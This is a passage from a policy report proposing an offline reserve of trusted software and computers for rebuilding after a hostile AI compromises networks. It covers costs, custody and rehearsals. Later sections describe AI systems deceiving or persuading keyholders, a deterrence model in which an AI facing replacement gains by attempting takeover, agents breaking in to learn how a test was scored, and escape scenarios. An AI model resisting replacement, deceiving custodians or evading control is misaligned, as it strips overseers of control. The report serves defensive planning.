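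A line also needs installation media. Banks wanted to send the new build to Maersk's offices on USB sticks, but the shops didn't have enough, so the company sent it over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte, and staff copied it onto sticks locally. People recovering from a worldwide compromise couldn't trust those networks, so an archive that has to serve many old PCs should include a few hundred blank discs and spare drives. Discs are safer than sticks because sticks have their own firmware.

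Maersk's staff recovered from NotPetya by erasing disks and reinstalling Windows. If the attack had also altered firmware, they would have had to clip a chip programmer onto every machine. At half an hour each (another guess), 45,000 PCs would take 22,500 hours, or 28 days for 100 people working eight hours a day. This would have rewritten only the main firmware chip in each PC.

The 18 machines in a small reserve fit into a single batch, so a team could have the first trusted computers within a day or two. The organisation's other PCs would take weeks or months, and many might never be worth trusting again.

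### Saudi Aramco's replacement drives

On 15 August 2012 a virus called Shamoon erased files on computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) draws on the account of Chris Kubecka, a security adviser whom Aramco hired afterwards. By Kubecka's account, the attack partly wiped or destroyed 35,000 computers. Staff pulled the cables out of servers around the world and went back to typewriters and fax machines. Aramco then flew representatives to factories in Southeast Asia, where they bought 50,000 hard drives straight off the production lines. Aramco took five months to bring its system back online.

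Aramco's own account was much more favorable. Two weeks after the attack, it said it had cleaned about 30,000 workstations and restored all its main internal services (The Register, 2012). It didn't respond when CNNMoney asked it to confirm Kubecka's account. The two accounts may describe different things, since a company can get its main services running long before it finishes rebuilding its network.

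Nobody has publicly settled how the attackers got in, either. Kubecka recalled a technician clicking a link in a scam email, while *Shamoon (2012)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, attributes the breach to an insider with privileged access. If it was an insider, new drives alone would not have kept that person out, which is why the clean room needs two people present and a log at the door.

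Aramco's oil production continued because it ran on separate, isolated systems, which is encouraging for anyone planning a recovery. The way the company replaced its drives is less encouraging. Aramco was rich enough to buy ahead of every computer maker in the queue, and Kubecka said that this raised prices for everyone else until January 2013. After a worldwide attack, thousands of organisations would be in the same queue, waiting for drives from factories that might be compromised too.

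### Data with nothing to run it on

The British Library lost its servers in a cyberattack but kept most of its data. The attackers encrypted its onsite backups, according to *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026), a report by Databarracks, which sells backup services. In December 2023, about five weeks after the attack, staff confirmed that they had found unaffected backups of the digital collections and catalogue records.

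The British Library had nowhere to put its backups, because the attackers had destroyed servers to slow the recovery. The library says in its review that it could not bring back its major software in its old form, because the makers no longer supported it or it wouldn't run on the new, more secure systems. Staff would also have to validate each dataset before restoring it.

The British Library restored a searchable catalogue in January 2024, but the whole programme, planned for 18 months, has taken far longer. *Restoring our services*, the library's November 2025 update, describes the continuing task as rebuilding "from the bottom up". According to Databarracks, readers did not regain access to electronic publications catalogued before the attack until April 2026.

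A recovery seed with the old software, its installers and a few machines of the right age would have helped the library a great deal. The library might still have refused to use it, because running unsupported software on a new network would have undone the security improvements. The seed's users face the same conflict, but they can avoid it by running the old software on the isolated network. The library also had advantages they might lack. Its cloud-based email, finance and payroll kept working, and it was rebuilding on equipment it had approved and bought before the attack.

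In August 2023, the Danish hosting company CloudNordic was moving servers between data centres and connected some that were apparently already infected to its internal network. The attackers used that network to reach the administration systems and encrypted everything, including the primary and secondary backups. Most customers lost all the data they had stored with the company. A recovery team could repeat this mistake by connecting one unchecked machine to a clean network to save time.

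### Restored servers are not restored production

Chiu concludes in a review of factory ransomware that a factory can rebuild all its servers and still be unable to make anything, because it may lack valid quality records, trusted logins for its operators or a way to reach its suppliers.

Chiu searched six academic databases and found 2,307 records, or 1,987 without duplicates. Reading titles and abstracts cut these to 835, of which 342 were used as core evidence and 427 as background. Another 28 government, company and incident sources brought the total used to 797. Chiu derived nine ways a recovery can fail from these sources.

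| Failure | What goes wrong in a factory | What to do in a recovery from a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency blindness | Planners treat systems separately, and one missing piece blocks production | List everything that one service needs |
| Backup over-trust | Staff assume that the newest backup is clean | Choose the copy with the best evidence |
| Identity trust collapse | Nobody can trust the accounts and passwords | Create new ones inside the clean room |
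| No proof of recovery | Nobody can show that the restored systems are clean and work properly | Keep a signed paper log of every check |
| Unsafe reconnection | Computers rejoin pumps or robots before anyone has tested them | Test with the equipment disconnected, then under an operator's eye |
| False belief in segmentation | Remote access or a forgotten gateway joins "separate" networks | Trace the cables instead of trusting the diagram |
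| Capability mismatch | Servers run, but the plant can't make, inspect or ship goods | Count useful output, not machines |
| Unmanaged degraded operation | Manual workarounds continue without limits or safety checks | Give each one an owner and an end date |
| Supplier dependency failure | The plant is ready but its suppliers or carriers aren't | Agree with them beforehand how to communicate |

It is a good checklist but doesn't show which failures are most common. Chiu worked alone, did not read all 342 core records in full, and warns against treating the counts as frequencies. Reinfection during recovery is the most important failure when the attacker may still be active, but public reports contain little about it. Chiu therefore left it out of the nine failures and listed it as a gap in the research.

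In place of full recovery, Chiu proposes a smaller goal called Minimum Viable Factory Recovery, the least that a plant needs to resume limited but valid production. The plant picks a mission M, such as making one product for 48 hours. D(M) is the set of everything the mission depends on, including people and suppliers. The mission can start only if every item d in D(M) passes four tests:

A(d) ≥ a_min, T(d) ≥ t_min, E(d) ≥ e_min and S(d) = approved

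A is availability, T is trust, E is the strength of the evidence for that trust, and S is approval under the plant's safety procedures. Chiu calls this a decision aid, not a proof, and each plant sets its own thresholds.

Narrow missions are much easier to start because every item a mission depends on has to pass. Suppose, as a simplification, that each item has a 95% chance of being ready, independent of the others. A mission with 20 dependencies then has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being able to start, and one with eight has a 66% chance. A hospital using a seed might therefore begin with blood tests for one ward instead of its whole records system.

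Chiu also compares three recovery plans for an imaginary factory. Restoring the newest backup is quickest but brings back compromised passwords. Restoring systems in order of dependency is better but leaves doubts about the backup. The third plan uses an older, verified backup, a few new logins, one isolated production cell and suppliers confirmed by hand. It takes the longest, but it is the only plan Chiu would approve outright. Chiu's scores for the plans are illustrative, and nobody has tested the comparison in an experiment, but the reasoning fits Maersk, where a single missing directory delayed the recovery of thousands of servers.

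### A plan for rehearsals

Maersk had never practised for losing all its computing everywhere at once. Banks said in 2019 that the company had no plan for it, as reported in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. Maersk now has one plan for working without any computers and another for bringing them back. A rehearsal should cover both, because a hospital, for example, must keep treating patients while technicians check digests.

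RAND's exercises are a model for the first kind of rehearsal. Each takes two hours and needs 10 to 16 people, who don't have to prepare. In the scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, the players first face an attack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. Many players decided that the country would need secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a response plan, all prepared before the attack. The exercises gather informed opinion but don't test whether these measures would work, which requires restoring real machines.

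| Rehearsal | Who takes part | How often | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, two hours | Decision-makers, keyholders, a service manager and someone playing the attacker | Twice a year | Time to decide, and decisions based on a message nobody verified |
| Restoring one machine, one day | Two technicians who didn't write the instructions, and an observer | Every year | Hours to the first working machine, missing items and requests for help |
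| Restoring one service, up to a week | Technicians, programmers and the people who use the service | Every three years | Hours to the first useful result, output per day, old passwords reused and unsafe connections |

The yearly rehearsal can use the test copy and test machines that staff already take out for their annual checks, so it doesn't expose any more of the archive. The same two technicians shouldn't do it every year, or restoring from the archive will come to depend on what they remember.

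The observer should also plant faults. One working disc might contain an altered file, one printed sheet might have a wrong digest, and a caller might imitate the director and ask the team to skip a check. The observer should judge the team by whether it stops when it meets a fault. A team that gets a machine running in four hours but misses the altered file has done worse than one that takes nine hours and finds it. Afterwards the observer collects every planted item and checks it off a list, because a wrong digest left in the folder would disrupt a real recovery.

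The rehearsal should also cover communication. The British Library's crisis team lost its email and met over WhatsApp. At Maersk the office phones failed, and Banks had an assistant write phone numbers on paper. A hostile AI might read phone messages or imitate their senders, so participants should begin the rehearsal by putting their phones in a box and meeting at a place they agreed on earlier.

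A rehearsal can contaminate the archive. Someone may open a sealed copy to make the exercise more realistic, or return a practice machine to the reserves after it has been on the office network. If a driver is missing, a technician may download it, and the file may end up in the next layer with no record of where it came from. If staff correct the instructions on an office laptop and reprint them, an intruder could change a step or a digest before the file reaches the printer.

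Anything staff use in a rehearsal should stay out of the sealed stock for good. A stripe of paint makes the practice machines easy to recognise. The team lists missing items on paper, and the archivist adds them to a new layer through the usual checks and leaves the old discs unchanged. Before a new edition of the instructions replaces the old one, someone should read it aloud and compare it with the old text.

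Calendar invitations, video recordings and automatic meeting notes from a rehearsal could also show an intruder where the copies are, who holds the keys and which faults the team failed to notice. Staff should plan the rehearsal on paper, write the results by hand and store them with the archive.

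## Cost, custody and the case for and against

A modest national reserve would probably cost between $12 million and $41 million over ten years, most of it in salaries. The budget has to cover machines, guards, rehearsals and the people who check the discs.

### What a national reserve would cost

The estimate assumes three sites with 100 computers each, the 374 GB full distribution in a dozen dated layers, and one permanent team. Those 300 computers would not be enough to rebuild a country. If each recovery team needs 27 stored machines to be almost sure of having ten that work after ten years, the reserve would equip 11 teams, which would have to make clean installation discs for everyone else.

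The prices are round planning figures, so a buyer should replace them with suppliers' quotations. Amounts are in millions of dollars over ten years.

| Item | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 computers | $600 to $1,500 each | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Switches, screens, printers, spares and tools | $100,000 to $300,000 in all | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Discs, tapes and their drives | About 200 discs, and two tape drives per site | 0.04 | 0.08 |
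| Fitting out the stores | $100,000 to $400,000 per site | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Rent, power and guards | $30,000 to $150,000 per site per year | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| Permanent staff | 4 people at $150,000 a year, or 10 at $200,000 | 6.00 | 20.00 |
| First assembly and testing | 6 to 15 extra person-years at the same rates | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Rehearsals and outside inspectors | $50,000 to $200,000 a year | 0.50 | 2.00 |
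| Renewal in year ten | The first three rows again, and half the assembly work | 0.77 | 2.33 |
| Contingency | 20% | 1.94 | 6.77 |
| Total | | 11.6 | 40.6 |

Staff account for about three-quarters of the cost before contingency. Doubling the assumed cost of computers would raise the total by less than 4%, so the total depends far more on the size of the team. Four people could keep the archive in order but would struggle to rebuild the important packages from source, while ten could do both.

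The estimate leaves out the manufacturers' software for pumps, power stations and hospital equipment, which each operator has to collect. It also leaves out local reserves. If 100 hospitals and utilities each bought 27 machines at $1,000 apiece, the total would be only $2.7 million, but every site would also need somebody to look after the machines.

### Who should hold it

Software can be left with many custodians, including ones that nobody fully trusts, because anyone with the printed digests can check a disc. Computers can't be checked that way, so they need to be kept in a few guarded stores.

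A government can pay for those stores and guard them. It can also decide in advance who gets the machines, which volunteers can't. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine that Estonian officials helped write, proposes that each country name its "Minimum Viable State", the handful of functions whose loss would harm life, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state. A government with 300 computers could sensibly use that list to decide who gets them first.

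If a single government controls the archive, one forged or foolish order could affect every copy. Putting at least one site abroad reduces that risk. Estonia already keeps copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's. Several governments could also hold machines for one another, but agreeing on the rules might take years, and each would worry that the others had tampered with its machines.

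National libraries are good at keeping things for a long time, and their staff don't change with every election. But the British Library's experience suggests they should hold discs and printed digests, not the only working computers. Companies have the best engineers, but they can go bankrupt or change their priorities. An AI company is a particularly awkward custodian because the hostile AI might be its own model.

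Volunteers are the cheapest custodians. Thousands of people could each keep the 85 GB minimal set on a disc at home, and an attacker would find it very hard to trace all the copies. Some would be scratched, lost or out of date, but the people rebuilding would need only one copy that matched the digests.

### Deceiving, bribing or persuading a custodian

A hostile AI that can't reach a vault over a network can still try to influence the people who hold the keys. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists evidence that AI systems can fabricate data to deceive their operators and pick out vulnerable users and manipulate them.

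The easiest way for a hostile AI to destroy the archive is probably to tell its custodians a plausible lie. Custodians in three countries might receive official notices falsely saying that a batch of discs contains a dangerous flaw and must be destroyed. This could work even if every custodian is honest, so no custodian should be able to destroy a copy unless representatives of two other sites are present.

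A bribed keyholder can do only limited damage to the discs, because a swapped disc will fail the digest check and a destroyed one has copies at other sites. Tampering with the computers would be more useful to an attacker, because nobody may ever notice it. Inspectors from another site should check the seals, since the local staff may have been bribed.

The risk that an AI could persuade a custodian to help it is harder to judge. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligent AI couldn't count on persuading people and would risk detection by trying. They suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, and admit that their argument is a hypothesis. There is some evidence against relying on a single person. In games that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky organised from 2002, a person playing a confined AI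 used only text to talk some gatekeepers into letting it out. But those gatekeepers had agreed to keep talking for at least two hours, whereas a custodian can refuse to start the conversation.

Suppose a hostile AI has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of winning over any one keyholder, independently of the others.

| Keys needed to open the store | Chance the AI gets it opened | Chance the AI can keep it shut |
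|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Any two of three is the best rule for a store that people must be able to open in an emergency. They can apply it to a lock's combination by splitting the number into shares. Take 42 as the combination and 7 as a secret step. The three keyholders get 42 + 7 = 49, 42 + 14 = 56 and 42 + 21 = 63. Keyholders one and two can subtract 49 from 56 to find the step, then take it away from 49 to get 42. One share alone doesn't settle the combination. (Real schemes use much larger numbers and remainders after division, so that a single share gives away nothing at all.)

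These figures assume that the AI has to win over each person separately. *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explicitly makes a similar assumption, that a person an AI has persuaded can't use the same method to persuade a colleague. The post makes an exception for information that people feel compelled to pass on. A convincing fake proof that the archive was poisoned would be one example, and a keyholder who believed it might repeat it to the others.

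Keyholders may also consult the same AI model without thinking of it as a shared adviser. If all three ask it whether a notice looks genuine, it could influence all three. They should make decisions about the archive using the printed criteria, without an AI assistant.

Splitting custody of an archive between jurisdictions helps against pressure that physical security can't stop, such as a court order, a new minister or a coup, but it does little if all the custodians are deceived at once.

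### Secret or public

A secret archive is harder to attack, but outsiders can't inspect it, and a future finance ministry may cut a programme that voters don't know about. The people who need the archive may not know it exists. A hostile AI may also discover it from purchase orders without anyone noticing.

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will learn how a system works, and that only the key needs to stay secret. The same principle suits an archive, whose keepers should publish its existence, contents, digests, custody rules and inspection results. They should keep secret the keyholders' names, the shelf positions and the shops where they will buy the next machines. One extra copy in an undisclosed place is worth having, as long as the plan works without it.

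### What governments and institutes have proposed

No government, AI company or research institute is publicly known to have proposed or funded a reserve of trusted software and computers for rebuilding after a hostile AI, though a classified programme could exist. Several public programmes closely resemble one.

The nearest precedent is CI Fortify, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote for operators of essential services. It asks them to be able to cut their vital control systems off from all other networks for three months while keeping the service going, and to rebuild those systems completely, even when their normal backups can't be trusted. It also asks them to keep tested, known-good backups of firmware and settings offline, and to decide in advance where to put spare equipment. It is meant to protect against foreign states and criminals.

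CISA announced an American CI Fortify in May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), it isn't binding, and it assumes that phones, internet and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may already be inside. In July, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australia and other partners on isolating vital systems, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2026) points to related British and Canadian work. An operator that followed all this would have much of a recovery seed for its own site, but would still need compilers, older layers and a cut-off date.

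Other plans are less like an offline archive than they sound. The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a reserve of computing for national crises, and a pilot office now exists. But NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, describes the reserve as a way to coordinate access to supercomputers, cloud services and experts. Those machines would also be suspect after a worldwide compromise. The US draft plan for a "black" cyberattack, the worst of six levels, sets out how agencies would work together (Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). A bill in Congress would require the Department of Defense to set recovery times for its critical data and test them against realistic attacks by other states (SC Media).

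Two suggestions come from discussions of AI. EconoTimes' *Former Homeland Security Adviser Urges U.S. AI Cyber Preparedness* reports that Charles Marino, a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security, said in a television interview in November 2026 that sensitive organisations should keep disconnected computing systems as emergency backups. *Preserving and continuing alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how to preserve AI safety research through a global catastrophe, on CDs, long-lived tape or film in the Arctic World Archive. Such an archive would preserve the papers but wouldn't provide trustworthy computers.

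### The case for

A White House assessment put the worldwide damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. A reserve that could prevent a tenth of a $10 billion loss (the tenth is a guess) would break even if the chance of such an attack in ten years were about 1% to 4%, depending on which cost estimate is right. A worldwide compromise could cost far more. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a 2021 warning from Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that a cyberattack could trigger a market collapse if it stopped banks from tracking payments.

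Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. But their 5% is an illustration, and an archive would help least in the worst case. The argument for an archive depends on the chance of a bad but recoverable attack, and nobody has estimated that chance well.

The reserve would be useful even if no AI ever turned hostile. A hospital could use the same discs and spare computers after a ransomware attack, and a country at war could use them if it lost its foreign cloud services.

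Recovery also gets little attention from researchers. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and counted 452 safeguards.

| Purpose of the safeguard | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an attack | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detecting it | 141 | 31.2% |
| Limiting the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Repairing what it changed | 14 | 3.1% |
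| Recovering afterwards | 2 | 0.4% |

The review covers attacks on AI agents, not attacks by them, and its two coders agreed on a safeguard's purpose only 69% of the time. Some of the 14 repairs could easily count as recovery, but even if all of them did, the total would be only 16 out of 452.

### Whether resilience deters an AI

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation could deter some takeover attempts. An AI planning one would face more uncertainty if people could recover. Leaders would also be readier to shut down networks or power if they expected the country to survive it, so the threat of a shutdown would be more believable. The argument applies only to an AI that deliberately works against people. Gruetzemacher doesn't test the claim, but it is possible to work out when it would hold.

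Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at V, a failed attempt at L and carrying on as it is at S, and that an attempt has probability p of succeeding. It gains by trying if

pV + (1 − p)L > S, which means p > (S − L) / (V − L)

With V = 100, L = 0 and S = 40, the AI needs a better than 40% chance of success to gain by acting. If a recovery reserve and similar measures cut its chance from 50% to 30%, it does better by waiting. But if its developers plan to replace it next month, so that carrying on is worth only 2 (S = 2), it needs a chance of just over 2%, and a 30% chance is enough to make acting worthwhile. Gruetzemacher concedes that a system that expects replacement may take large risks. Developers replace their models often, so this could be the usual situation.

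The calculation also assumes that the AI compares outcomes in this way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a test was scored, and there is no sign that they considered whether people could rebuild afterwards.

Deterrence works better against people than against an AI. Raieste and colleagues want attacks on a country to become "non-decisive", so that the result isn't worth the attacker's effort. A foreign government that wants to embarrass a rival may give up if services return within a day. An AI trying to stay switched on has less reason to give up, because embarrassing anyone wouldn't help it.

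A reserve could slightly increase the danger. An AI that expected one to be ready next year would have a reason to act this year, or to choose a plan that harmed people instead of computers. Deterrence is a possible added benefit, but it shouldn't count for much in the decision to build a reserve.

### The case against

The most basic objection is that a vastly more capable AI would leave nobody to rebuild. That is right, and an archive helps only in cases where people can still regain control. An archive can't add to those cases, but better security might, for instance by giving power stations shutdown switches that no computer can override.

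A capable AI might also attack the archive first. Chen and colleagues found that recovery depended on whether the attacker could reach the backup, and the AI would have to send people to several buildings in different countries to reach this one. Early break-ins would warn everyone, but if the helpers waited until the main attack was under way, they would have to travel through the disruption it caused. This argument is weaker if the AI can recruit many helpers or control mobile machines, and it hardly applies to a reserve kept in one building.

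If the AI had acted before the cut-off date, the older layers of the software archive would be a fairly good fallback. Hardware has no such fallback once old unopened machines have sold out, which is a reason to buy the computers first and finish the software collection later.

A vault can't hold chip factories or power grids either. The 300 computers would wear out, and nobody could replace them until the factories were running on trusted equipment. But the world already has billions of chips, so a shortage wouldn't be the immediate problem. A few hundred trusted machines could check and reinstall many older ones, and could run the control rooms that restart a grid. They can't replace a burnt-out transformer or grow food, so the reserve is useless unless other people have planned for both.

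The claim that the money would do more good in prevention is harder to answer. Preventing an attack avoids the need to recover from it, and the same engineers could be testing AI models or repairing software. But prevention isn't reliable enough to be the whole plan. Truong-Le and colleagues found test results for 278 pairings of a safeguard with an attack, and rated the protection strong in only 32. Smith and colleagues report that many players in RAND's exercises thought it might be nearly impossible to respond well once rogue agents had spread as widely as they had in the scenario.

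Ordinary offline backups have a stronger competing claim on the money than AI safety research does. Many organisations still have none, and they are far more likely to be attacked by a ransomware gang than by a hostile AI. A country where this is the case should fix its backups first. It can then add the archive of trusted software and hardware at modest extra cost, because the locked rooms, trained staff and rehearsals will already be in place.

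An archive could also make drastic action look safer than it is. Gruetzemacher sees it as a benefit that prepared leaders would be more willing to shut down infrastructure. But if the alarm is false, a shutdown could kill people, and the archive would do nothing for patients who depend on electricity. RAND argues more broadly that if AI incidents spread through infrastructure and supply chains, the ability to recover could decide whether a nation survives. That supports building a reserve, but not lowering the standard of evidence for a shutdown.

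### Where the archive changes the outcome

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI systems by their capability and how deeply they have spread, and puts accidental loss of control in a separate group. The value of an archive would differ greatly from case to case.

| Scenario | What has happened | What the archive adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | A weak AI resists shutdown on a few machines | Little, because ordinary clean images are enough |
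| Recent escape | A very capable AI has got out but still depends on a few computers | Little if people catch it in time |
| Swarm | Modestly capable agents have copied themselves across cloud services and home devices | A great deal, because people can't clean every machine and the agents can't enter a vault |
| Entrenched rogue AI | A very capable AI has spread widely and is preparing for people's countermeasures | Possibly the difference between recovery and failure, if people still hold the buildings, roads and power stations |
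| Slow capture | People have come to depend on AI over many years and lost the skills to do without it | Almost nothing, since nobody decides to open the archive |

The archive therefore changes the outcome in the middle cases, where an AI can compromise most networks but can't take physical control. Nobody knows how likely those cases are. Small Wars Journal describes a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack as arguably the most pressing threat today, and an AI seizing drones as a future possibility. The break-ins of 2026 fit that view, since the agents got into company networks but controlled nothing outside them.

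The range will narrow if factories, lorries and weapons come to depend on software that an AI could take over. Even within that range, people would have to keep control of the stores and the electricity until the first rebuild is finished.
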